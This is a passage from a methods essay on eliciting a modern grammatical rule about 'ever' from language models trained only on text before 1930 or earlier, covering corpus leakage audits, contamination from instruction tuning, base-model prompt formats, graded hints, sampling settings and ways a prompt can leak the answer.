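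The test can miss leaked text if the model recalls few events. The TypewriterLM base model earned a strict pass on 0.9% of the events before its cutoff. Suppose that one in twenty of the later events, about 58, had leaked, and that the model recalled them at the same rate. We would expect about 0.5 strict passes (58 × 0.009), and the model would have about a 59% chance (0.991⁵⁸) of getting none, which would give it a perfect score despite the leak. The tuned talkie, which recalls 34.5% of earlier events, would almost certainly have passed at least one of the 58. But if only three events had leaked, even talkie would have had a 28% chance of passing none.

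That calculation is generous, because it assumes that leaked events are as well covered as events from the model's own period. Talkie scored 0.0% on the strict measure even though its developers know that its training data includes text about the aftermath of the Second World War. Sarkar and Vafa describe their own leakage tests as one-sided, and this one is too. If a model names an event from after its cutoff, it was almost certainly trained on later text, but it may have been trained on plenty of such text without naming any later event.

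### A leak made on purpose

Liu's Lüshi-1840 study has the best evidence of what a surprisal audit can detect, because it compares models trained with and without later text. Liu trained two models of the same design, each with 294 million parameters. The first was trained on the cleaned corpus, which was meant to end at 1840, and the second on the same corpus with 34.3 million characters (2.7%) added, mostly imperial court records from 1821 onward and books from 1841–1911. Liu measured both models' surprisal on long year-by-year histories that were in neither training set, and divided the first model's score by the second's. A ratio of 1 means the extra text made no difference.

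The ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02 for events in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. It rose to 1.07 for the 1820s, where the added records begin, and was between 1.10 and 1.20 from the 1840s on. When Liu trained the first model a second time, the two runs differed by at most 3% in any decade, so random variation between training runs does not explain the rise. The audit therefore responds to later text, and does so in the decades that the added records cover.

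But in an elicitation experiment the worry is a leak of a few pages, far less than 34 million characters. Liu's cleaned corpus also contained small leaks. The cleaning rules had removed paragraphs with telltale names and dates, so when a later search for the same names and dates found almost nothing, it proved only that the rules had run. Liu then searched for markers that the rules did not use and found at least four books that appear to be later than 1840, prefaces from the 1840s, a colophon of 1921, and a medical classic that still carried 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had revealed any of them.

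A rise in surprisal near the cutoff does not prove that the corpus is clean either. Liu tested a small model trained on a collection that included the main test history. Its surprisal on that history was lower than any other model's, as expected. But relative to a modern model's, its surprisal was still 9% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820.

### Searching for one concept

Event audits estimate how carefully the builders filtered the corpus as a whole, but they can't show whether it contains an explanation of a particular concept. A model trained on a 1970s article about "any" and "ever" could still fail questions about the moon landing, since the article need not mention any historical event. It's also possible for a model to answer detailed questions about Roosevelt without having been trained on any modern linguistics. To check for explanations of one concept, an experimenter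 has to search for that concept, starting with the training text. Luo and colleagues have released theirs, so anyone can search it.

Three sorts of search find different things:

| Search for | Examples for "ever" | What it mostly finds |
|---|---|---|
| Modern terms and names | "polarity item", "downward entailing", "Ladusaw" | later text |
| Paraphrases | "any" or "ever" close to "negative", "interrogative", "universal" or "whole class" | precursors, and later text in plain words |
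| Typical examples | "someone ever bought", "one man ever died" | discussions of grammar from any period |

The search for bad sentences is probably the most efficient. Ordinary writers don't produce "someone ever bought", so a page that contains it is likely to be about grammar (or badly scanned). "Someone has ever been" works less well, because old authors used "ever" to mean "always". All three searches need to allow for scanning errors, since "any" may appear in the file as "anv".

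Liu's experience suggests leaving some terms out of the filter so that the audit can search for them. If the builders have already deleted every document containing "polarity item", finding none in the audit is no evidence that the model never read the explanation.

The experimenter also needs to know how much the search misses. To estimate this, someone else can write twenty statements of the rule in the style of old grammars, add typical scanning errors, and hide them in a copy of the corpus. If the search finds, say, 17 of them, it would miss a real statement about 15% of the time, assuming the planted statements resemble real ones. A person then has to read the hits and establish when each passage was written, which may not be the date of the volume it appears in.

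The model itself provides a second check, and for a corpus that is not public it may be the only one. The experimenter takes a published statement of the rule from after the cutoff, gives the model the first half, and measures the surprisal of the rest. A low value alone means little, because the ending may be easy to predict. Comparing the statement with a false version is no help either, because a model that had worked out the rule for itself might also prefer the true one. The better comparison is with a new paraphrase that is equally true and that nobody has published. A second model, which cannot have read the original, shows whether the published wording is simply easier to predict:

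L = [B(paraphrase) − B(original)] for the model under test − [B(paraphrase) − B(original)] for the comparison model

B is the surprisal of the ending, in bits per byte. For the comparison, the experimenter might train a small model on old books whose dates a person has checked.

In an invented example, the model under test scores 1.95 bits per byte on the paraphrase and 1.60 on the original, while the comparison model scores 2.00 and 1.90. Then L = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Over an ending of 80 bytes, that is 20 bits, so the ratio of the published wording's probability to the paraphrase's is about a million times higher for the model under test than for the comparison model. One such result could be chance, but getting it on most of a dozen published statements would be hard to explain without leakage.

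A narrow test like this may find what broad ones miss. Liu gave the model trained on the first, badly dated corpus a list of imperial reign names up to the one current in 1840. The model's most probable next character was the first in the name of the reign that started in 1851. In the model trained on the repaired corpus, the same character ranked 203rd. None of Liu's other tests on the models detected the late material in the first corpus.

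The completion test needs a positive control made up of statements that are certainly in the corpus, such as definitions from well-known old grammars. If the model does not favour their exact wording, its failure to favour Ladusaw's wording is no evidence that his explanation was absent from the corpus. Even when the control works, the test mainly detects memorised wording, and a model might have learned the idea from a loose summary without any particular sentence becoming more probable.

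### When the explanation is older than the cutoff

Leaked text at least tends to contain modern vocabulary, but a precursor such as Mill's account of the step from "some" to "not all" contains none. *Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a chapter on the ideas of Paul Grice, the philosopher behind the modern theory, quotes Mill's passage in full from an 1867 edition of his book on the philosopher William Hamilton. Grote was reviewing that book, which was first published in 1865.

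Mill imagines telling someone that he saw some of their children today. The listener may infer that he did not see them all, "not because the words mean it", but because he would most likely have said so if he had. Mill adds that this works only if the listener can assume that he knew whether he had seen them all, a condition that students still forget. His account contains most of the modern explanation of this inference.

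A search for typical examples, such as "some of" near "did not see them all", would find this passage, but a search for Grice's term "implicature" would miss it because Mill had no such word. Finding it would end the experiment for this concept, or at least shift the experiment toward something Mill did not explain.

For "ever" and "any", the search should include Jespersen's *Negation in English and other languages* (1917), a scan of which has been online since 2009. Its opening chapter, reprinted in *Selected Writings of Otto Jespersen* (1960), describes how negative words weaken over the centuries and speakers replace them with stronger ones. The chapter lists "ever" and "never" among pairs of positive and negative words, but gives no rule for where "ever" can appear. *A Prague School Reader in Linguistics* summarises another of Jespersen's observations, that speakers tend to attach the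 negative to the verb where they can, and illustrates it with the sentence "You mustn't ever tell anybody anything at any cost." A reader could learn from this example that "ever" and "any" accompany "not", which is a small part of the rule. The experimenter should read the whole book, and the school grammars of the period, for larger parts.

A grammarian of 1900 could also have listed the right environments for "any" without explaining them. Kirby (2014), in *Any as a Negative Polarity Item*, describes present-day "any" as possible under negation, in conditionals, in questions and in comparisons. Making that list takes patience and attention to usage, but no modern theory.

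Books on logic need searching too. For centuries they had taught that whatever holds of a whole class holds of each part of it, and they called a term "distributed" when a claim covers everything the term applies to. In "No one ate fish", the term "fish" is distributed, and in "Someone ate fish" it is not. This distinction is close to the fish test described earlier, so a model trained on text up to 1930 has almost certainly read the half of the general rule about inference, though probably in books that didn't discuss where "ever" goes.

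What the search finds decides what the model still has to supply:

| What a text from before the cutoff states | What the model's explanation must add |
|---|---|
| "Any" and "ever" go with negatives and questions | Why "every man who ever" and "before he ever" are good and "after he ever" is bad |
| A longer list, with conditionals and comparisons | A property that the items share and that sorts new expressions, such as "at most four of the" |
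| What holds of a class holds of its parts | The connection between that inference and "ever" |
| The connection itself | Nothing, so the experimenter needs another concept |

Because of the logic books, the third row probably applies, whatever the grammars turn out to contain. The target should then be the connection, and an answer that only recites the principle about classes and parts should not count. The experimenter has to set this standard before seeing any answers, since it is easy to decide afterward that whatever the model added was the important part.

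### What instruction tuning adds

A clean base model can still pick up modern influence during instruction tuning. The first stage of talkie's tuning used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. Next, talkie answered invented requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judged the answers. Training made the preferred answers more probable, and the judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last stage used selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this tuning shapes talkie in ways foreign to 1930. Afterwards, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists, like a modern web article.

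A preference for modern explanations would be harder to spot in the judge's choices than a fondness for lists. Claude can give the modern linguistic account of "ever". If any of the invented requests concerned the use of words, the judge could have rated answers higher for being closer to that account, and tuning would then have moved talkie toward it without talkie being trained on any linguistics text. Searching the original corpus could not reveal this, so the experimenter would have to inspect the tuning requests and the answers the judge preferred.

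Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's tuning data more tightly. Every answer in the data comes from a passage written before 1914. A program accepts an answer only if each of its words appears in that passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", with some allowance for inflected forms and scanning errors. An answer drawn from a passage on lighthouses could not use the word "entailment", or even "affirmed" or "class", unless the passage did.

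The questions are less strictly controlled. Claude Opus wrote those for the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked them for modern knowledge. For the larger set of 287,860 pairs, Luo and colleagues trained their own base model on the first 1,000 pairs to write questions, and a modern model then filtered the results. The vocabulary rule also restricts only words, not ideas. The general rule for "ever" can be stated without modern words, and a page from an old logic book might contain every word needed. Still, a modern idea would have to be expressed in the vocabulary of one old passage, and the restriction seems to reduce performance only modestly. In a comparison on 376 requests suitable for a historical model, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which was tuned on answers that modern models wrote freely.

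Tuning can also expose a leak already in the base model. TypewriterLM's only strict pass in the recall audit came from a tuned version. Luo and colleagues print an answer from that version that correctly dates the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919, but they had not traced the answer to any document. The base model may have contained the information without being able to produce it, or the tuning may have introduced it. For the word "ever", running the completion test on both versions would help distinguish these possibilities. If only the tuned model favours the modern wording, the tuning is the likelier source, and that model's explanations of the rule are suspect even if the training corpus was clean.

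## Writing prompts that ask for the concept without naming it

Suppose that talkie-1930 passes the tests with "every man who" and "before", and that a search of its training text finds no statement of the general rule. Asking it "What is the rule for using the word *ever*?" may not produce an answer, because a base model only continues documents. It may write more questions, as if the first were the opening line of a school examination.

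Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, report that modern base models given a bare question tend to repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or answer it badly. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that base models deteriorate or copy boilerplate when they receive chat-style instructions. The experimenter therefore has to write the opening of a document that would naturally continue with the rule, without stating the rule in the opening.

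### How much a direct question misses

In the recall test by Luo and colleagues, the talkie-1930 base model gave the right year and further correct detail for 2.9% of events before its cutoff, and the instruction-tuned version did so for 34.5%. When only the detail counted, the figures were 8.8% and 53.3%. Each question began "Do you know about the following event", which is not how old books usually introduce an event.

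The modern models used to tune talkie may account for some of the gain. Levine and colleagues say the invented requests included direct requests for information. If talkie gave the right year in one answer and a wrong year in another, Claude, as the judge, could reward the right one, and training would reinforce a fact that the base model recalled unreliably. Facts may also have come up in the later conversations with Claude.

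This probably explains only part of the gain. A judge that passed on modern knowledge in general should also have improved talkie's recall of later events, but neither version earned a strict pass on any event after 1930. Relaxed passes rose from about three to about nine. (The invented requests may have dealt mostly with older subjects, which would weaken this argument.)

TypewriterLM is better evidence, because every answer in its tuning data came from a passage written before 1914. Its strict passes rose from 5 of 576 events to 21 after training on only 1,030 examples, and to 36 after training on the larger set. A thousand examples can't cover many of those 576 events, so the model must have gained mainly by learning how to answer. These fourfold and sevenfold rises are smaller than talkie's twelvefold one. Talkie's larger size and the encyclopedias in its tuning data may explain the difference,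 but the judge may too. Running the same questions on a version of talkie tuned only on the old reference books would help separate these causes.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. Underwood and colleagues attach a "metadata frame" to every question in *Chronologic*, such as a note that the answer should come from an American encyclopedia of 1897. On knowledge and inference questions, the base model's written answers scored only about two points below the tuned model's, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The frame may have helped the base model, or the long instructions may have hurt the tuned one. The questions also differ from those in the recall test, since some require a calculation and others have "insufficient information" as the right answer.

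An experimenter could reasonably run both versions and give more weight to the base model's answers, because no modern judge has shaped its explanations. Research on games may offer another reason to prefer the base model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their tuned versions at predicting what real people did in games. The base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons on games with repeated rounds, while the tuned models usually did better on one-round textbook games. The researchers argue that tuning pulls predictions toward what people endorse and away from what they do. Grammar has a similar split between the rules people endorse and the ones they follow, so a tuned model might lean toward the schoolbook rule when explaining "ever", even if its own usage follows the general one. This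 is a guess, since the study did not test grammar.

### Prompts for the "ever" rule

A base model's output depends heavily on the last few words of the prompt. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the start of a data record whose next entry had to be the player's decision. When they removed this structure, the base models gave the possible decisions so little probability that the results were unusable. A request for an explanation likewise works best if it stops partway through a sentence that only an explanation could finish. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) shows how to convert an instruction into this form. It gave tuned models a request beginning "In a sentence, describe" and base models an unfinished sentence ending "I would write the following:".

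The sample prompts below are invented and untested. The plainest is the opening of a section in a grammar book:

> CHAPTER XIV. OF ADVERBS. § 212. The word *ever*, in the sense of *at any time*, has its proper places in a sentence. The rule for them is this:

This prompt reveals that a rule exists, and that the experimenter doesn't mean "ever" in its old sense of "always". Its weakness is that a good imitation of a grammar book will repeat what most grammar books contained. If that was the school version, about negatives and questions, then the school version is the most probable continuation, even for a model that could produce something better. One remedy is to imitate an author who disagrees with the others, by adding "The common rule, that it belongs to negatives and questions, is too narrow." But the experimenter has to count that sentence as a real hint.

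Dictionary and encyclopedia entries look similar but will probably work less well, because a dictionary lists meanings. Luo and colleagues asked a tuned TypewriterLM what various words meant. It defined "stamp" partly as "the act of stamping", and for both "gear" and "fellow" it wrote that the word was a noun and "as such, applies only to" certain things. The model had learned the style of a definition, but some of its definitions had little content.

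Another method is to show the model a few finished explanations of unrelated rules and let it write the next one:

> *A* and *an*.—We say *an hour* but *a house*, because the choice depends on the sound that follows, and not on the letter.
>
> *Since* and *for*.—We say *since Monday* but *for three days*, because *since* gives the beginning of a time, and *for* gives its length.
>
> *Much* and *many*.—We say *much water* but *many cups*, because we measure the one and count the other.
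>
> *Ever* (at any time).—We say

The examples show the form of an answer, which is a contrast followed by "because" and a general reason. They don't mention "ever", and the model has to find its own sentences to contrast. It may fail by copying the examples too closely, such as by writing that "ever" gives the length of a time. The experimenter should also avoid example rules about classes and their parts, since these would hint at the answer.

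In 2023, Lin and colleagues had a tuned Llama-2 model answer 1,000 requests and checked at each token what the base version would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the token was among its top three choices 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However" and "Thank", and they were largest near the start of an answer. This measures how well a base model continues an answer that is already under way, which is easier than starting one. They then built URIAL, which gives a base model a short preamble and three fixed examples of well-written answers before the new question. With strong base models such as Mistral-7B, URIAL did as well as instruction tuning or better.

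*RIDE* (2025) later chose and restyled the examples on explicit principles, and with them the base Mistral-7B beat its instruction-tuned version on all three test sets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, found that examples mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer. They removed the examples after ten tokens, kept only a compact internal representation of them, and got better results than with the examples left in place. This suggests that, for elicitation, a few well-chosen opening words, such as "The reason is that", may have much of the effect of three full examples. They would also give the model less to copy.

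These results may not carry over fully to a historical model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been trained partly on the output of other language models. Their training text could include thousands of chatbot answers, whereas talkie's should include none.

A third format takes advantage of the fact that old newspapers and magazines printed readers' questions with replies. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses a modern equivalent, in which a base model receives a conversation as plain text that stops just after the next speaker's name. For "ever", the experimenter could imitate a letters page:

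> TO THE EDITOR.—My daughter wrote in her composition, "One man who ever bought this house died in it." Her governess struck out *ever*, but could give no reason. Can you supply one?—PERPLEXED, Bath. Our correspondent's governess was right, and the reason is that

The letter includes one bad sentence and identifies the word at fault. If the letter left out its last few words, the editor might just correct the sentence or recommend a good grammar book. Even with those words, the editor might give the true but unhelpful answer that "ever" is superfluous.

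A longer list of sentences gives the model much more to go on:

> RIGHT: No man ever bought it. WRONG: One man ever bought it. RIGHT: He died before he ever bought it. WRONG: He died after he ever bought it. RIGHT: Every man who ever bought it died in it. WRONG: Every man who bought it ever died in it. The rule which divides the right from the wrong is that

The model could infer a correct answer from the prompt, so such an answer is weaker evidence of elicitation. The model may also give a superficial pattern, such as that the right sentences contain "no", "before" or "every". Without the final line, a base model will probably just add more sentences.

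The experimenter can also coin a word and let the model define it:

> There are places in a sentence which admit the word *ever*, and places which refuse it. The former I shall call *dorrel* places. All dorrel places have one property in common, namely that

Unlike a list of sentences, this indicates that the places share a single property. The coined word shouldn't resemble a real one, because "downward" would give the answer away and "negatory" would suggest the wrong one. The likely failure is a circular definition, in which a dorrel place is one that admits "ever". A base model might also mistake the word for a scanning error or invent a Latin origin for it.

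Finally, the experimenter can take the examples from the model's own output. The experimenter has the model continue ordinary passages from novels and collects the first twenty sentences it writes with "ever". A program can then move "ever" elsewhere in each sentence and keep the versions in which the model gives the word the lowest probability. Both lists go into a prompt like the one above, with the model's own sentences marked right and the altered ones marked wrong.

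This prompt contains plenty of evidence for the rule, but most of it comes from the model's training, so a correct answer would still count as elicitation. The model need not recognise the sentences as its own. Song and colleagues found a lack of introspection, so talkie would probably process them much as it does anyone else's. The main practical difficulty is that many of the twenty sentences may contain "ever since", "for ever" or "ever so", which follow other rules. The experimenter should decide how to exclude these before collecting any sentences.

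### From a bare request to a near-definition

If the model states the rule in the letters page but not in the grammar book, the extra sentence in the letter may have helped, or the format may have suited the model better. To tell which, the experimenter should keep one format and add hints one at a time. In the example below, each level keeps everything from the levels above it, and the counts are invented.

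| Level | What the prompt adds | Correct answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The grammar-book opening, which says only that "ever" has a rule | 0 |
| 1 | Three worked explanations of unrelated rules | 0 |
| 2 | The common rule about negatives and questions is too narrow | 1 |
| 3 | All the places that admit "ever" share one property | 2 |
| 4 | "Every man who ever bought it" is right, and "one man who ever bought it" is wrong | 14 |
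| 5 | Nine more pairs of sentences | 37 |
| 6 | The reader should consider what a statement about a whole class implies for its parts | 61 |
| 7 | "*Ever* may stand wherever that which we say of a whole class must hold" | 95 |

At level 7, the model only has to add something like "of every part". It could do that by remembering logic books, so 95 correct answers would show almost nothing about implicit knowledge of "ever". At level 6, the prompt supplies half of the rule, and the model has to supply only the connection with "ever". At level 4, the prompt gives one pair of sentences, and the model must supply the rest.

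This is why the experimenter should report the weakest hint that works. In the invented results, "14 correct answers in 100 at level 4" is a much stronger finding than "95 in 100 at level 7", because the model had to contribute more. The same count at level 1 would be stronger still, because that prompt contains no information about where "ever" can go. The experimenter should also report the counts for the other levels. A gradual rise suggests that the model gets part of the answer from each hint, while a jump at one level shows which piece of information it lacked.

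Experimenters should define "works" before the first run, for example as at least 10 correct answers in 100. Each level should start from a fresh prompt, so that nothing the model wrote at one level can help it at another. The order of the levels is partly a guess, since three worked explanations might help more than a pair of sentences. Experimenters should also measure how much each hint gives away by showing the same prompts to a reader who lacks the implicit knowledge.

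Level 7 is still worth running. If the model can't complete even that sentence, its failure to state the concept at level 0 may reflect weak writing or an unsuitable format, so the experimenter shouldn't conclude much about the concept.

### Wording that suits the period

Modern phrasing can make a historical model look less capable than it is. Luo and colleagues showed this with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They removed the questions that needed knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 of 10,042. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote some of those in the prose of the 1800s, producing 2,048 questions with about the same task and difficulty. For example, "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

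| Model | Old topics, modern wording | Old topics, old prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900, base | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie-1930, base | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern topics changed the scores by 1.4 points at most. Changing the wording raised the scores of two of the historical models by about four points and lowered those of the modern models by seven and twelve. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2.

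Talkie gained only about one point from the rewriting, which was not statistically significant. Its training text runs to 1930, so the original wording may have been more familiar to it than to the other models, and the antique wording may have been a little too old. The two columns of percentages cover different numbers of questions, though the significance tests compared the same 2,048 questions before and after rewriting. The evidence for period wording is therefore good for historical models in general but inconclusive for talkie.

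In prompts about "ever", the experimenter should avoid modern technical terms such as "licensed", which linguists now use for positions that allow a word, and "context" in its technical sense. "Place", "admit" and "affirm" are safer. Old texts also often print "someone" as two words. The prompts don't need to sound archaic, though, and a modern chatbot asked to write them will tend to overdo the old style. Underwood and colleagues noticed that frontier models put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where those words don't belong.

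The experimenter can check the wording by measuring the model's surprisal on the prompt, in bits per byte, and comparing it with the figure for passages of similar length from real grammars of the period. If the grammars average 1.1 and the prompt scores 1.7 (again invented numbers), something in the prompt is probably unlike the training text, perhaps a modern phrase, a strange layout or the coined word.

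A date or title at the top of the document may also help. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each *Chronologic* question with the wrong frame, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points, depending on the type of question. A historical base model may pay less attention to a frame than a modern model like GPT-5.4 does. By the dating program's estimate, the base talkie's answers were about 30 years too late on average, compared with about 13 for the tuned version. An elicitation prompt should use an invented title, because the name of a real grammar might lead the model to recall that book.

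### Sampling, and fixing the prompts in advance

A base model rarely gives the same continuation twice, so the experimenter has to decide how to draw the samples. The main setting is the temperature T, which makes the model's choices more or less predictable. If the model assigns the next token i a probability pᵢ, the program draws it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

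Greedy decoding suits talkie badly, although it gives a single reproducible answer. In *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)*, a version of the base model prepared for standard software, agaralon warns that greedy decoding can trap the model in repeating one token and advises a temperature of at least 0.5. The examples there use 0.8, and one also sets "top-p" to 0.9, so the program draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

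With a temperature of 1 and no top-p, the share of correct answers estimates the model's own probability of a correct answer. A temperature of 0.8 will probably produce more coherent prose. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter makes it beforehand and uses it at every level. Trying both and keeping the better result would give the experiment a second chance to succeed.

With few samples, a lack of correct answers is weak evidence that the model can't produce one. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten of ten attempts about 11% of the time. Zero correct answers in a hundred attempts rules out rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence, while 10 in 100 puts the true rate between roughly 5% and 18%. A hundred samples per prompt is therefore a sensible minimum, and a few hundred would be better for comparing neighbouring levels.

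For their Python test, Levine and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model would get it right at least once in a hundred attempts. That is a fair test of whether an ability exists at all, because running the program shows whether it works. The same standard would be too generous here, because a model that states the rule 2% of the time has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A reader who knows the right answer is also likely to find one remark that seems to fit among a hundred vague ones about "ever". It is better to report how often the model states the rule.

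The experimenter also has to decide where an answer ends, because a base model will continue into the next section of the grammar. Taking only the first complete sentence, or the first hundred tokens, prevents anyone from searching three pages for a good line. The prompt and the answer share Talkie's window of 4,096 tokens, which is ample for any of the prompts above.

Each level needs several wordings, since a base model can fail because of how a single prompt is worded. *Narrowing the Horizon* used 64 prompts, made by filling three slots in a template with four options each. For the "ever" rule, five wordings of each level, with a hundred samples from each wording, would show whether a result depends on one particular phrase. With eight levels, that comes to 4,000 short answers.

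The experimenter should finish all this wording before running any of it on the model. Rewriting a prompt until the right rule appears steers the model toward an answer the experimenter already knows, and the finished prompt may hint at that answer even if no sentence in it mentions classes and parts. Some trial and error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict which formats a 1930 model will handle well. The experimenter can do it on another rule, such as the one for "since" and "for", and then replace that rule in the worked explanations with a fresh one. Once the formats produce sensible explanations for the practice rule, the experimenter writes the prompts for "ever", deposits a dated copy with the sampling settings and the definition of success, runs every prompt once, and reports them all.

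## How a prompt can supply the answer

Fixing the prompts in advance stops an experimenter from rewriting them until the right rule appears, but even a first draft can contain the answer, as in the hint "*Ever* may stand wherever that which we say of a whole class must hold". Help is harder to notice when it comes from the form of the question, the choice of examples, or the decision to print one output out of two hundred. All of these are prompt leakage, meaning information about the target concept that reaches the model through the prompt or the way somebody chose it.

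### Words, menus and presuppositions

A single word in a prompt can supply the answer. For example, old logic books use "distributed" to describe the term "fish" in "No one ate fish". A prompt asking whether "ever" needs a distributed term near it contains no modern vocabulary, but it leads a model trained on those books to the principle about classes and parts. The model could then produce the correct rule by continuing the logic lesson, whether or not it had learned where "ever" goes.

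One defence is to remove the field's vocabulary from the prompt. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do this when they turn landmark discoveries into puzzles, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution and can't just recognise its name. The puzzle can still give away the answer, because whoever writes it knows the solution and will probably keep the details that matter and drop the ones that don't.

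Even a paper's title can reveal some of its content. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research ideas, tested whether five models already knew ten recent papers. It gave the models only the titles, because an abstract would have revealed some of the content, and none of the 50 answers showed knowledge of a paper. This precaution was sensible, but it wouldn't work for every paper. The title of Ladusaw's dissertation, *Polarity Sensitivity as Inherent Scope Relations*, already reveals what kind of explanation it offers.

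A prompt that lists possible answers reveals more. Suppose it asks whether where "ever" can appear depends on the tense of the verb, the length of the sentence, the rank of the person addressed, or whether a claim about a class also holds of its parts. A model that chose at random would be right a quarter of the time, and one that had learned even a little about how people write such lists would do better, because the correct option, the last, is by far the most elaborate.

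In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot form new explanatory hypotheses. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains, he accepts that they can pick the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause for which no wording exists yet. Even if he is wrong about that, the distinction is useful because a prompt that lists candidate answers replaces the harder task of inventing an explanation with the easier task of choosing one.

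Some questions presuppose part of the answer. Asking a model "Which of these assumptions is wrong?" reveals that one of them is. The Decoder's account of Zahavy's argument includes a good example of how much this can give away. Before Einstein, the only known anomaly in Newton's theory of gravity was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers reasonably attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Someone who asks a model which of Newton's assumptions fails has already ruled out that explanation.

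The prompt with the coined word "dorrel" has the same problem. It presupposes a common property, but a grammarian of 1930 might have been content with a list.

An experimenter could avoid presuppositions altogether by letting the model choose the question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) applies this idea to astronomy. Its system proposes research questions from the literature available at an earlier date and is scored on whether scientists later worked on them. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had earlier suggested testing whether a model starts to ask the right questions about a discovery it hasn't read about. Letting the model choose seems too demanding for the "ever" experiment. A base model left to itself will almost never ask why "one man who ever bought this house" sounds wrong, so the experimenter has to raise the subject and then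 count the information the question gives away.

### Demonstrations with the same structure

Worked examples can leak without mentioning the subject at all. Suppose that one of the explanations placed before "ever" was this invented one:

> *Every.*—We say *every soldier was paid*, because what we affirm of the whole regiment must hold of each man in it.

The model could explain "ever" by keeping the second half of this sentence and changing a few nouns, and the result would be close to the general rule. All it would need to know about "ever" is that it was the next word on the list.

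Talkie's coding test shows how hard it can be to decide whether a model did more than this. Levine and colleagues took the problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises, and put randomly chosen Python functions before each one as examples. In the problem that talkie solved with a one-character change, the prompt itself also contained the encoding function. The central part of that function is

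(ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26

Here ord turns a letter into a number, and "% 26" wraps around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. Talkie's decoder has the same expression with "- 5" in place of "+ 5".

Levine and colleagues think this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". Their reading has some support, because the full line contains two plus signs and changing the other one would not have produced a decoder. Talkie also had to leave everything else unchanged.

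On a sceptical reading, the prompt had already supplied much of the answer. The prompt, as reproduced in Levine and colleagues, named the new function "decode_shift" and explained that it takes text from the encoder and returns it decoded. The model could copy a line from the prompt, and it had a hundred chances to make one useful change. A model that usually copies and sometimes swaps a plus for a minus would also occasionally solve this problem.

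The published example can't settle the matter, but other problems could. One could give the model an encoder that moves the first letter of a word to the end. The decoder then has to move the last letter to the front, which takes several coordinated changes to the code. Another could ask for a function that applies the original encoder twice. The right answer is "+ 10", which a model that has only learned to flip a sign would get wrong.

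Whichever reading is right, the prompt supplied the language, the formula and the fact that the second function should undo the first, so the test would be weak evidence of elicitation.

### Evidence selected with hindsight

A list of facts can reveal the answer even if every fact on it is old and true, because someone who knew the answer chose the facts. Suppose an experimenter could build a right and a wrong sentence from any of 1,024 pairs of words, and picks "before" and "after". Marking one sentence right and the other wrong gives the model one bit of information. The choice of that pair can give it up to ten more (log₂ 1,024), because it shows which contrast matters. A base model can use this information without reasoning about the experimenter's intentions, since it can learn from old grammars that examples nearly always illustrate the rule that follows them.

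*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) measured this problem in drug discovery. Language models judged which drug targets (the molecules a drug acts on) were promising, using evidence from a database of linked facts. When the evidence came from the present-day database, it often included the outcome the model was supposed to predict. Scores with that evidence held steady across the years tested, as one would expect if the leaked fact gave away the answer equally well every year. Scores without the leak tended to fall, though not significantly in the comparison with trial history.

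The choice of test can also introduce bias. Luo and colleagues used Gemini both to select historical events and to grade the answers, and they acknowledged that this biased their results toward events within the modern model's knowledge. Picking a famous discovery for a historical model to repeat creates a similar problem, because the discovery's fame depends on what happened later.

Hassabis's question about general relativity is an example. He proposed it as a test of general AI at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's. The 1911 cutoff makes a large difference. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read one of the theory's central ideas, at least if its training text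 included German physics journals. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to come up with that idea itself or get it from the prompt.

### Prompts tuned against the answer, and the best of many outputs

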